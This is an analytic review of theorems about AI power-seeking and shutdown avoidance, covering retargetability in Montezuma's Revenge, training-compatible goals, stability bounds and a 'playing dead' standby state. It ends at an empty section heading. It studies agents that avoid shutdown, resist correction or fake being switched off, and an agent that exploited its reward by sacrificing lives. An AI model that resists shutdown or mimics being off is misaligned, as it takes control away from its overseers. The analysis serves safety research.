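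> The procedure **[1]** takes a parameter from the space **[2]** and chooses between the outcome sets **[3]** A and B. Suppose that in each orbit, n permutations **[4]** turn every parameter that favors A into n parameters in the space that favor B, and that no two permutations produce the same parameter. Then every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that favor B as favor A.

| Blank | Simplified Pac-Man | Numbered dial | Cleaning robot |
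|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Procedure | Any EU-determined rule | Choose the ghost at 1 and a fruit otherwise | Maximize average reward |
| 2. Parameter space | All utility functions over three outcomes | The numbers 1 to 6 | All reward functions over five states |
| 3. Outcome sets | A: the ghost; B: the cherry and the apple | A: the ghost; B: the cherry and the apple | A: staying in Off; B: staying in the kitchen or the study |
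| 4. Permutations | Exchange the ghost with either fruit (n = 2) | Exchange 1 with any other number (n = 5) | Exchange Off with either room (n = 2) |

The 2021 schema had separate blanks for the environment and the discount rate. The 2022 schema includes both in the procedure, because they help determine which outcome a given parameter leads to. Having fewer blanks doesn't make the schema easier to apply, since the user still has to know both to show that the permutations work.

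The parameter space is a useful addition because it lets users state what they know about the designers. Thorstad complains that power-seeking theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agents, and so show at most that those people need to use some judgment. A user of Theorem 3.6 could respond by excluding the utility functions that no sensible designer would choose, then checking whether the permutations still lead to parameters inside the space. The parameter space in Theorem A.13, however, includes every utility function.

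In structuralist terms, Theorem A.13 is an intermediate specialization of Theorem 3.6. It restricts the procedure to a class of decision rules and leaves the outcomes unspecified. For a procedure outside that class, such as a learning algorithm that may never discover some outcomes, the user has to establish retargetability separately.

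## 2022: Montezuma's Revenge and reinforcement learning

Theorem A.13 covers how an agent chooses among outcomes it already knows how to reach. Turner and Tadepalli also wanted to apply Theorem 3.6 to learning, so they analyzed Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is known to be hard for reinforcement learning because rewards are rare. They asked whether most reward functions would lead an agent to leave the first room.

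The procedure in the schema is now an entire training process. It takes a reward function as its parameter and produces a policy that then plays the game. The policy may differ from run to run because training involves chance. Retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy.

| | First action | Last screen | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
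| Parameter | A reward for each action in each state | A reward for each possible screen | Four numbers, one per kind of item |
| A | Going down | Screens possible without leaving the first room | Ending with only the first room's key |
| B | The other four actions | Screens that require leaving | Ending with a sword, torch or amulet |
| n | 4 | Size of B divided by size of A, rounded down | 3 |
| Formal result covers | Greedy choice and a simple learner | A maximizer, if B is larger than A | A maximizer, if all four numbers are positive |

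### The first action

The agent begins on a platform above a ladder. Turner's version of the game has five actions: up (which does nothing at first), down, left, right and jump. An agent that picks one at random avoids going down 80% of the time. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If that action is down, swapping its reward with that of any other action makes the agent choose the other action. There are four such swaps, so greedy choice is 4-fold retargetable, and at least four fifths of the reward assignments in each orbit either favor the other actions or are tied.

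The learner in this example uses a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly tries actions to learn their rewards. Over 100 trials, it usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but with probability ε it tries one of the other four. Rewards are fixed, so a single try reveals an action's reward. The chance of never trying the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 8% for ε = 0.1. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that the learner nearly always finds the best action and is also 4-fold retargetable.

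They don't specify ε, and the conclusion can fail if ε is too small. Suppose ε = 0.01, the learner's initial estimates favor going down, and all five rewards exceed its initial estimates for the other actions. It then keeps going down unless it happens to try something better. In 100 trials, it never tries a better action 78% of the time if there is one, 61% if there are two, and 47% if there are three. It is therefore more likely than not to keep going down whenever that ranks among the top three actions, which happens in 72 of the 120 possible orders. With 300 trials, the learner would explore enough for the result to hold.

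Even when it holds, a result about first actions implies little about what happens later. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the route to the first key, which begins with climbing down the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a version of the game in which every action except down is fatal. Most rewards for actions would still favor something other than down, but by the 2021 theorems, most rewards for states would favor down because it keeps the agent alive. The results are compatible because the first permutes the rewards of actions and the second permutes the rewards of their consequences. Turner and Tadepalli consider tendencies over actions less worrying and less useful in practice, so they turn to where the agent ends up.

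### The last screen

In the next version, the agent plays for 1,000 steps and receives a reward only for the screen it sees at the end. Leaving the first room makes many more screens possible, because the agent can reach other rooms, point totals and inventories. The proof pairs every screen in A with a different screen in B, and repeats this with new screens from B until too few are left. Each complete pairing gives one permutation, so if A had 10,000 screens and B had 1,250,000, there would be 125 permutations, and at least 125/126 of each orbit would favor B or be tied.

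Exact copies are easy to find here because the game is deterministic and only the last screen counts. Any reachable screen can take the place of any other, however long it takes to reach. This avoids the timing problem that kept the theorems from applying to the cleaning robot at γ = 0.5. A screen shows only part of the game's state, but this doesn't matter either, because the rewards depend on the screens themselves.

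The agent could also leave the room, come back and wait, so its last screen might belong to A. Turner and Tadepalli prove a lemma showing that the agent is at least as likely to leave the room as to finish on a screen in B, and no more likely to stay than to finish on a screen in A. Counting final screens may therefore understate how often the agent leaves, but cannot overstate it.

They assume that B is much larger than A without counting the screens. The assumption is plausible for a long episode, but if each step is a single frame, 1,000 steps last only about 17 seconds, which leaves little time to fetch the key and get out. They also write that the analysis would proceed similarly if the game were random. The agent would then choose among lotteries over screens, and those lotteries might not have exact copies, as in Pac-Man with a randomly moving ghost.

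Leaving the room also does not increase the agent's POWER in this setup. Every final screen the agent can reach later in the episode was already reachable at the start, so its best available reward can only stay the same or fall. The agent leaves because most of the screens it might want are elsewhere, like the car on the one-way street that usually drives on even though this reduces its POWER. The count of screens does not establish Turner and Tadepalli's claim that decisions like leaving the room "will often correspond to gaining power".

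### Rewards for items

Most ways of assigning a reward to every screen would look like random noise to a human. Turner and Tadepalli therefore also consider a simpler reward defined by four numbers, the values of each key, sword, torch and amulet in the final inventory. If a sword is worth 5 and a key 2, finishing with both earns 7. Four different numbers can be assigned to the four items in 24 ways, so an orbit has 24 members.

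For a maximizer, they state that at least three times as many arrangements of the items' values favor leaving the first room as favor staying. They argue this by swapping the key's value with that of each of the other three items, none of which is in the first room. They state the result for all values, but the conclusion of their proof covers only positive ones.

They then argue informally about a learner that can explore three more rooms. If it stays in the first room, it can finish with nothing or a key. If it leaves, it can also finish with a sword, or with both. They reason that a learner that stays must value the key above the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword.

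But a sword and a key together are always worth more than a key alone if both values are positive. A learner that found the best inventory on this list would leave under every arrangement, and there would be nothing to retarget. The swap makes a difference only if the learner can't manage to finish with both. The following table assumes that the four values are positive and different, and that the learner picks the best result it knows how to reach:

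| What the learner can finish with | Arrangements favoring leaving | Arrangements favoring staying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the first room's key | 0 | 24 |
| A key or a sword, but not both | 12 | 12 |
| Any one of the four items | 18 | 6 |
| A key and a sword together | 24 | 0 |

### DQN and Go-Explore

The first row of the table describes DQN (deep Q-network), a 2015 algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action and explores by occasionally acting at random. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down two ladders, jump onto a pole and a platform, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, DQN still scored 0 after training on 200 million frames.

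Turner and Tadepalli infer from a published score of zero that DQN can't be retargeted out of the first room by changing the item values. They take the score from Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and reason as follows:

1. Picking up the key earns points, so an agent that scores zero never got the key.
2. The exits are locked and all the other items are outside, so it never got any other item either.
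3. Every reward it received in training was therefore zero, and would also have been zero under any other item values.
4. Training would have gone the same way whatever the item values were.

The third step is the weakest, because a score of zero in test games doesn't rule out that the agent occasionally found the key during training. The conclusion also applies only to item rewards. A reward for getting closer to the key might guide DQN to it, so whether an algorithm is retargetable depends partly on which reward functions the designers consider.

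Go-Explore is an algorithm that stores the places it has reached, returns to them and explores from there. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports an average score of 43,763 on Montezuma's Revenge without special knowledge of the game and 666,474 with it. The best run completed 1,441 levels. A later paper, *First return, then explore* (2020), reports scores well above the human record of 1.2 million. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore to be highly retargetable because it can find many final inventories and return to them.

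However, these scores come from training on the game's own points. They show that Go-Explore can reach many parts of the temple, but not that it would go elsewhere if the item values changed. Turner and Tadepalli did not train any agents, so they inferred the contrast between DQN and Go-Explore from other researchers' results.

*First return, then explore* describes a version of Go-Explore in which losing a life carried no penalty. The agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. It often reached the treasure room with no lives to spare, where a bug in the software kept it from advancing to the next level. The researchers responded by ending each episode at the first death. Sacrificing lives doesn't contradict the theorems, since losing a life is not a terminal state when the player gets another one, but anyone applying the theorems to a game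 has to check which deaths end it.

### Does capability bring retargetability?

Turner and Tadepalli generalize from these examples that better reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. A good algorithm can train agents for many different tasks, so changing the reward can move the agent from one outcome to another. They illustrate this with a game-playing agent that receives a reward of 1 in the starting state and 0 elsewhere. Any reasonable algorithm will teach it to stay put. If the designers move the reward to the end of the game, a weak algorithm will never find it, but a strong one will train an agent that beats the game.

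Turner and Tadepalli apply the same reasoning to the real world. They suggest that trained agents in 2022 didn't resist shutdown because they couldn't yet learn the complicated sequences of actions required, and that most reward functions would produce power-seeking agents once training became good enough. They call this speculation, and it also assumes that different rewards give agents different internal goals.

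Part of the argument is hard to dispute, because the reward for an outcome can't influence what an agent learns if the agent never reaches that outcome in training. This kind of retargeting therefore requires some ability to explore, and exploration is still an obstacle in Montezuma's Revenge. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods that give agents an extra reward for exploring fail to score at all. Its own method made progress within 20 million steps, while an older one called RND needed 50 million. Whether an algorithm can leave the first room can thus depend on how long it trains.

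But exploration isn't sufficient. A learner might find the key, keep choosing it for its reward and never discover that a sword is worth more. The bandit learner with ε = 0.01 does this, and swapping the two values wouldn't change its behavior. An agent can also be very capable without being retargetable. One that learned by imitating recordings of a single excellent route might score highly and still ignore any change in the item values. The claim is more plausible for algorithms that learn from rewards, because a better one usually does well on more reward functions.

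"Retargetable" can also be misleading here, because the definition works in only one direction. In the last row of the table of inventories, the learner leaves under all 24 arrangements. Like the random chooser in Pac-Man, it is retargetable only trivially, and its designers could not use the item values to keep it in the first room. Greater ability has made the learner more likely to leave and reduced its designers' control over whether it does.

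Researchers could test the claim directly by training several algorithms of different strength on all 24 arrangements of the item values, repeating the runs to average out chance, and counting how often each algorithm leaves the room. This would raise the analysis to grade 4. For now, the results for maximizers are at grade 3 if one accepts the assumptions about the game, and the arguments about DQN and Go-Explore are at grade 2.

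### Shorter proofs and other games

Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their proofs for this one game take several pages, and suggest that more lemmas might make the theory quicker to apply to realistic cases. They conjecture that if a procedure converges to another that favors B for most parameters, as a learning algorithm may converge to optimal behavior with more training, then under mild conditions it will also favor B for most parameters after some finite time. Users would then not have to analyze every stage of training. The conditions would need some care, because an algorithm may take arbitrarily long to distinguish two options whose rewards are nearly equal.

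Nobody appears to have proved this conjecture or repeated the analysis for another video game. Turner's dissertation contains the same study of Montezuma's Revenge. *Natural Abstraction* (2023) adapts the style of argument to the question of which information most agents would want to keep when they can't keep all of it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking. The list includes optimal policies, goals learned under certain assumptions, and reinforcement learning in gridworlds, but no game as complex as Montezuma's Revenge. The closest later use of Theorem 3.6 is in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023), which applies it to a trained agent that can shut down or keep running in an unfamiliar situation.

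## 2023 to 2024: extensions to trained agents

The 2021 and 2022 theorems count rearrangements of a reward function, but training an agent rules many of them out. Krakovna and Kramar, both at DeepMind, asked whether the count still favors avoiding shutdown once training has narrowed the agent's possible goals. They proved that it does, under several assumptions, for an agent in a situation it never met in training.

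### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states of a Markov decision process into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behavior in the visited states is optimal.

They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior was optimal both under a reward for reaching the coin and under a reward for reaching the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a 2022 experiment, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training feedback was correct.

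Krakovna and Kramar mention only these two types of reward function, but their definition allows many more. A level with the coin halfway along consists of states the agent never visited, so a training-compatible reward function can assign them almost any values. For example, it could give a large reward for standing next to the third obstacle.

### The shutdown setting

The theorem concerns a state that the agent did not visit in training. One action there leads with certainty to a terminal state, which represents shutdown, and all the other actions keep the agent running. No state has a negative reward.

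The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas in the 2021 theorems an agent that shuts down stays in the terminal state and collects the reward at every later step.

Some other states may be *recurrent*, meaning the agent has a policy that is certain to return to them again and again. For each recurrent state, let V be the expected discounted number of visits, starting from the new state and counting a visit at step t as γᵗ⁻¹. If the agent can enter a room on its first step and stay there, V = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. If the room is two steps away, V = γ/(1 − γ), which is greater than 1 only when γ is above 1/2. The shutdown state gets exactly one visit, on the first step, which counts as 1. A recurrent state *qualifies* for the theorem if V > 1. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit, so every recurrent state the agent can reach eventually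 qualifies.

### Swapping two rewards

By Proposition 3, if shutting down is optimal, then swapping the shutdown state's reward x with the reward y of any qualifying state makes shutting down suboptimal.

1. Shutting down earns γx. Going to the other state and revisiting it earns at least γVy, because any other states along the way can add to the total but not reduce it.
2. Shutting down is optimal, so γx ≥ γVy. Since V > 1, x is greater than y.
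3. After the swap, shutting down earns γy, and revisiting the other state earns at least γVx.
4. γVx is greater than γx, which is greater than γy. Shutting down is therefore no longer optimal.

Theorem 2 uses these swaps to show that the agent's choice is n-fold retargetable away from shutdown, where n is the number of qualifying states. By Theorem 3.6, in each orbit of training-compatible reward functions, at least n times as many favor staying on as favor shutting down.

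The proof checks three conditions. Proposition 3 shows that each swap changes the choice. Krakovna and Kramar argue that the swapped reward functions remain training-compatible because the swaps change only the rewards of unvisited states.

The remaining condition is that two different swaps never produce the same reward function. Suppose swapping shutdown with room 1 in one function gave the same result as swapping shutdown with room 2 in another. Shutdown had a higher reward than either room in both original functions. The first swap therefore leaves room 1 with a higher reward than room 2, and the second does the reverse, so the results cannot be the same.

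### A building with nine rooms

Suppose the cleaning robot has been trained in private houses and now stands at the entrance of an office building. It can switch off or enter any of nine rooms and stay there. The building has 11 states: the entrance, Off and the nine rooms. At γ = 0.9, each room has V = 10, so all nine qualify. In each orbit, at least nine times as many reward functions favor entering a room as favor switching off, and at least 9/10 either favor a room or are tied.

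In the following table, the rewards for the training states stay the same while the rewards for the building vary. Switching off is optimal only if its reward is at least ten times that of the best room.

| Rewards of the 11 states | How often switching off is strictly best |
|---|---|
| One state has 1, the other ten have 0 | 1 arrangement in 11; a room is best in 9, and 1 is tied |
| The whole numbers 1 to 11, in any order | Never |
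| Independent and uniform between 0 and 1 | With probability 10⁻¹⁰ |

The top row has exactly the 9 to 1 ratio that the theorem guarantees. In the other rows, the robot is even less likely to switch off, because staying in a room yields ten times as much as shutting down when the two rewards are equal.

This also explains how the theorem avoids the timing problem that blocked the earlier results. In the original five-state house, switching off was optimal in 70 of the 120 orderings of the rewards at γ = 0.5. If the agent receives the reward for Off only once, that number falls to 8, even though the house and the rewards are the same. A goal that places lasting value on being off would now need a very large one-time reward, and few orderings give Off one that large.

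### Which assumptions carry the result

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and invite others to relax them or investigate how likely they are to hold.

| Assumption | Its role | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | Provides a reward function to rearrange | The count has no clear connection to the agent |
| The goal is a uniform draw from the training-compatible set | Turns a share of goals into a probability | The probability can be much higher or lower |
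| States and actions are finite | Keeps orbits finite | The proof needs another way of counting |
| Rewards are nonnegative | Prevents losses elsewhere from canceling a repeated reward | Most goals may favor shutting down |
| The discount rate is high | Makes V greater than 1 | Fewer states qualify, possibly none |
| The agent can't reach any training state from the new state | Leaves every recurrent state free for swapping | Only unvisited recurrent states count |

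Finiteness is assumed mostly for technical convenience. The last assumption could also be weaker, since Proposition 3 still holds if some training states are reachable, provided they are not counted in n.

The assumption of nonnegative rewards matters because shutdown ends the stream of rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward changes how attractive it is to keep running. If every reward in the office building lay between −1 and −0.2, switching off would give a total reward of at least −1 (before discounting the first step), while staying in a room would give at most −2. The robot would therefore switch off under every arrangement. Training does not ensure that the goals an agent learns have only nonnegative rewards.

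Krakovna and Kramar can conclude that the agent is *likely* to avoid shutdown because they assume its goal is drawn uniformly. If training instead makes each goal that favors shutdown w times as likely as each goal that favors staying on, the guaranteed probability of avoiding shutdown falls from n/(n + 1) to n/(n + w), where n is the number of qualifying states. With nine such states, it falls from 90% to 50% when w = 9, and to 10% when w = 81.

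The draw is also hard to define. Multiplying a training-compatible reward function by any positive number gives another one, so the set has no uniform distribution if rewards have no upper limit. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, suggests limiting the size of rewards and rounding them to make the set finite. Limiting their size alone would be enough, because a uniform distribution over a bounded set gives a reward function and its swapped version equal weight.

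Thorstad's main objection is that a uniform draw ignores everything the agent has learned about similar situations. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. The last three options hardly reduce the chance that the person will walk away, because their experience of theft and of other animals still applies. Under a uniform draw, learning not to steal garden snakes would have no effect on whether an agent steals an albino one.

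The same is true of shutdown. Suppose the cleaning robot had learned to switch off on request in a million houses. The theorem would still give 9/10 in the office building, because none of those houses contains the building's states. CoinRun is also evidence against assuming a uniform draw from all training-compatible goals. The agent reliably ran to the end of the level, whereas a goal drawn that way would often have sent it somewhere else.

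Thorstad's objection means that anyone applying the theorem needs evidence about how training shapes behavior in new states, which the theorem replaces with a uniform draw. The objection does not refute the theorem, and agents do sometimes generalize badly. Thorstad adds that Krakovna and Kramar do not argue that such shutdown settings are common or that agents in them would cause a catastrophe.

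### Gaps in the proof

Besides the six assumptions, the proof relies on details that a user would have to check.

According to the supporting Proposition 1, if a recurrent state is reachable, some policy reaches it with probability 1 and then keeps returning. The proof assumes that some policy completes the first part of the journey with probability 1. This may not hold if "reachable" only means that the agent has some chance of getting there. For example, if the only way into a building is an elevator that stops at a random floor and then breaks down, no policy guarantees reaching any particular floor.

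This gap is easy to repair because Proposition 3 requires V to exceed 1 but doesn't require the agent to be certain of reaching the state. If the agent reaches the state with probability p and can then stay, V is multiplied by p but still grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A room that the robot enters immediately with probability 1/2 qualifies when γ is above 1/2. If the probability is 1/100, γ must be above 0.99.

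The proof of Proposition 3 treats the inequalities in steps 2 and 4 as strict, but they are not strict when x = 0. In that case, shutting down can be optimal only if every reward the agent could collect is also 0. Swapping two zeros changes nothing, so an agent that breaks ties by shutting down will still shut down.

In the top row of the nine-room table, the tie occurs when the entrance has the reward of 1, which the robot collects whatever it does next. If ties lead to shutdown, the count becomes 9 to 2, and the share favoring a room falls to 9/11, or 82%. Adding unvisited states that the robot can't reach would lower that share further. The theorem holds if all rewards are positive, or if the procedure favors shutdown only when shutdown is strictly better.

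Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get from the new state back to the training states. But whether the swapped rewards remain training-compatible depends on whether the agent can get from the training states to the new state. Changing the reward of an unvisited state can change how much reward the agent could have received by acting differently, even though it doesn't change the reward the agent did receive in training.

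Suppose that during training the robot could have left a house and walked to the entrance of the office building in one step, but always stayed to clean for a reward of 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 9. If Off in the new building has a reward of 5 and everything else there has 0, leaving to switch off is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so staying is optimal. If the reward of 5 is swapped to one of the rooms, leaving is worth 40.5. Staying is then no longer optimal, so the swapped reward function is not in the set.

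CoinRun avoids this problem because the agent can't walk from one level to another. The theorem holds when the agent could not have reached the swapped states from its training states, but it does not automatically cover an agent that could have entered the new situation earlier and chose not to.

### Training as a filter

In terms of the 2022 schema, Krakovna and Kramar's parameter space is the training-compatible goal set. One outcome set contains the shutdown action, and the other contains all the other actions. The permutations are the swaps, and the procedure is to choose an optimal action in the new state.

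Their notation describes the procedure as an algorithm that produces an optimal policy "on the training data". This would leave the policy's behavior in the new state unspecified, since that state is not in the data. But Proposition 3 begins with an optimal policy that shuts down in the new state and ends with one that does not. So the agent must also act optimally where it has no experience, which includes reaching a recurrent state and returning to it.

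Turner and Tadepalli had removed the assumption of optimality, but this application brings it back. The proof uses training only to rule out goals that don't fit past behavior. It includes no neural network, learning rule or account of how an agent comes to have one goal rather than another.

The swap does not require the agent to be strictly optimal. A Boltzmann-rational agent would also be retargetable if it knew the correct long-run value of each action. The difficult assumption is that the agent knows these values, because an agent that misjudges an unfamiliar building might not respond to the swap at all.

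The result is an intermediate specialization of Theorem 3.6 that leaves the environment and training history unspecified. Krakovna and Kramar use CoinRun to illustrate the goal set, but the example includes no shutdown choice, and they do not check whether it meets Theorem 2's conditions. The result therefore stays at grade 2.

### Stability when the environment changes

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, prove that in some cases an agent that shuts down properly in testing will also do so in a slightly different environment. The 2023 theorem instead assumes that the new situation is cut off from training.

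Some states are designated as safe, and an agent can't leave these once it enters them. Safe states can represent shutdown or any other irreversible handover of control to humans. A policy is *ε-optimal* if, from every state, its expected reward is less than ε below the best possible. An environment is *(N, ε)-safe* if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average, wherever it starts.

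For example, suppose a robot has one task. Finishing it earns a reward of 1 and switches the robot off, while waiting earns nothing. At γ = 0.9, a policy that finishes with probability p at each step has value p/(0.1 + 0.9p). To be within ε = 0.1 of the best value, p must be above about 0.47, so the robot takes fewer than 2.2 steps on average. The environment is therefore (3, 0.1)-safe.

Gunter and colleagues measure how similar two environments are with a *bisimulation metric*, which compares states by what happens in them. The distance between states s and s′ is

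d(s, s′) = max over actions of [c₁ × (difference in reward) + c₂ × (distance between the next states)],

where c₁ and c₂ are positive weights that add up to 1. If the next states are random, the formula uses the least total distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Because the distance between next states depends on the states after them, the definition takes the whole future into account. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

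Theorem 5.7 states that if an environment is (N, ε)-safe, every sufficiently similar environment is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that no unsafe state in the new environment is too similar to a safe one. The tolerance is halved, and the bound on the expected stopping time rises by one step. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. Take a policy that is ε/2-optimal in the new environment, and let the agent act the same way in the corresponding states of the old one.
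2. The environments are so similar that the change costs less than another ε/2. The policy is therefore ε-optimal in the old environment and reaches a safe state there within N steps on average.
3. The transition probabilities in the two environments are also nearly equal, so the average time in the new one is at most one step longer.

For the robot with one task, any policy within 0.05 of the best value in a sufficiently similar environment would stop within 4 steps on average. Gunter and colleagues note that ε/2 and N + 1 can be replaced by values as close to ε and N as one likes if the environments are similar enough.

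The theorem does not specify in advance how much similarity is enough, and the permitted change may be too small to be useful. The distance is computationally demanding to calculate in large environments. The result also requires a known reward function, so it doesn't address goal misgeneralization. Gunter and colleagues think near-optimal agents for real-world goals are extremely unlikely ever to exist, but may be achievable in restricted settings such as chess.

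The definition of safety is weak too. A machine that switches itself off at random with probability 1/1,000 at each step stops after 1,000 steps on average, so it would count as safe for N = 1,000 even if it resisted every earlier attempt to switch it off.

### Playing dead

Gunter and colleagues show that the condition about similar states is necessary. They add a state that resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave, and say an agent that enters it is "playing dead", after similar behavior by digital organisms in simulated evolution experiments.

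The robot's off switch might instead put it into standby, where at each step it can choose an action that earns a reward of 0.001 and wakes it with probability 0.001. If it keeps choosing this action, it stays in standby for 1,000 steps on average. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bisimulation distance between standby and Off is less than 0.01. Reducing the reward and the wake probability can bring this distance as close to zero as desired, but a robot that always enters standby still never shuts down for good.

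Theorem 5.10 states that in such an environment all near-optimal policies fail to reach a safe state. In Gunter and colleagues' construction, every other policy fails too, because every transition that led to shutdown now leads to the new state. The example shows that a very small change under the metric can remove an environment's off switch, but it does not show an agent choosing to deceive its operators.

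In a variant, the robot can choose between Off, worth 0, and standby, worth slightly more. An optimal policy chooses standby, but the difference is so small that a near-optimal policy could choose either. A single near-optimal policy that chooses standby is enough to break the guarantee, so anyone relying on Theorem 5.7 first has to check for states that resemble shutdown.

### Language models

Another result by Gunter and colleagues applies to a fixed policy and doesn't need a reward function or near-optimality. They designed it with language models in mind:

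- A state is an *embedding*, the list of numbers with which the model represents its input internally, together with facts about the world that the model can't see.
- An action is the next token, a word or part of a word that the model produces.
- The policy is the language model itself.
- Safety is the probability of eventually reaching a safe state.

A small change in the wording of a request moves the embeddings slightly and may change what happens after each action. Gunter and colleagues measure the total change as

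½ × |S| × b × (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in transition probabilities),

where |S| is the number of states and b limits how quickly the model's output probabilities can change as an embedding moves.

Theorem 6.5 limits how fast safety can fall. For sufficiently small changes, the loss of safety divided by the total change is less than

(number of safe states) × [1/(1 − λ)] × [1 + 1/(1 − λ)].

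Here λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach safety. It is close to 1 when the agent tends to stay among those states for a long time. With one safe state, the limit is 110 for λ = 0.9 and 10,100 for λ = 0.99. Safety can increase abruptly without any such limit, because even a tiny new chance of shutdown can eventually stop an agent that would otherwise have run forever.

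For instance, suppose a system stops with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise continues, so λ = 0.9 and it is certain to stop eventually. A change in its environment then gives it a probability of 0.001 per step of escaping to a place where it can never be stopped, and reduces its probability of continuing by the same amount. These two changes total 0.002, so the theorem allows safety to fall by up to 0.22. The actual probability of stopping falls from 1 to 0.1/0.101, a loss of about 0.01.

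The bound is much looser for a real language model because there are so many states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of just ten tokens. If each continuation is a separate state, even tiny shifts in the embeddings can add up to an enormous total change. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may permit only impractically small changes.

Gunter and colleagues also expect the problem to get worse as models improve. A more capable model is better at telling tests from real use, so its embeddings of the two will probably be further apart. Developers could at least measure this distance, and they could estimate safety in the original environment by running the model many times in a closed test environment and counting how often it shuts down. Gunter and colleagues did not calculate b or λ for an actual model or test their bound on one.

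These stability results do not specialize the orbit schema. The power-seeking theorems vary the goal within a fixed environment, whereas the stability theorems vary the environment and hold fixed a policy or a standard of near-optimality. The stability proofs use no orbits or permutations of rewards. Both sets of theorems use Markov decision processes and concern shutdown, but the stability theorems have their own blanks to fill in: two environments, a set of safe states and a measure of distance. The language-model construction partly fills in these blanks but includes no check of the conditions for a named model.

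### Theorems of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have proved a version of Krakovna and Kramar's theorem that replaces the uniform draw with gradient-based training, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step. Newer results address parts of the problem.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proposition that an optimal agent that sees only part of its environment does not switch off if continuing has a strictly higher expected value. The proposition allows for hidden information, which the 2021 theorems left out, but it follows directly from the definition of an optimal policy. It does not show how many goals make continuing more valuable.

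Lemma 1 of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. This supports the premise behind the training-compatible goal set, that two goals can produce the same behavior in training and different behavior elsewhere. The lemma shows that misgeneralization is possible but does not give the probability that the agent will learn a goal that favors staying on.

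*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two idealized ways of training an agent across many game levels. Training for the highest average reward can leave the agent with the wrong goal if levels that distinguish the wrong goal from the right one are rare. Minimizing the worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best possible reward on any level, is robust against this. In the filter model, such training adds states that distinguish between goals to the visited set, which rules out more goals. The method needs access to the distinguishing levels before deployment and a reliable reward signal in them. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns a situation that training never reached, where the method would need other assumptions.

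Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider reward functions that partly reward things people want only as a means to something else. They construct a simple environment in which even a slight mixture of means and ends makes an agent that optimizes the reward perform badly under the true reward function. Such an agent could pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake, because its reward function rewards that goal directly. The paper shows this sensitivity to a mistaken reward in one example and makes no claim about most reward functions.

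Replacing the uniform draw would require an account of which goals training favors. Training might favor simple goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses a uniform distribution over reward functions in its own measure, but describes Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to give simple ones more weight. Calculating Kosoy's version would require searching over all utility functions and all universal computing machines. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) approaches simplicity through singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how complex models learn. It suggests that a policy can change qualitatively through sudden transitions during training.

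A preference for simplicity could make a reward function more likely than its swapped version. For example, rewarding shutdown in every building may be simpler than rewarding it everywhere except in a certain office and rewarding room 7 there instead. The count of rearrangements would then no longer give the probability of staying on.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the question experimentally, using agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each evaluated in over 250 environments unlike those in training. It introduces latent policy gradients, a method that predicts the agents' behavior in new environments from how they were trained, and that fits the data well. This is evidence that training carries information about behavior in new situations that a uniform draw would discard. The method is a predictive model, though, and does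 not prove that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

The direction of training's effect may also vary. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines versions of the language model OLMo-3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Behavior resembling instrumental convergence can decrease during this training, and comparing only the first and last versions can miss rises and falls in between. The evidence comes from one model family, one benchmark and one method of judging responses.

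## 2022 to 2026: objections to counting reward functions

The power-seeking theorems count reward functions. The abstract of Turner's (2022) dissertation came close to treating this count as a forecast when it suggested that, because most agent goals conflict with human ones, an agent "would very probably resist correction". Later that year, Turner rejected an assumption behind this claim. Other critics have since questioned whether such counts are evidence about real machines at all.

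### Reward as a training signal

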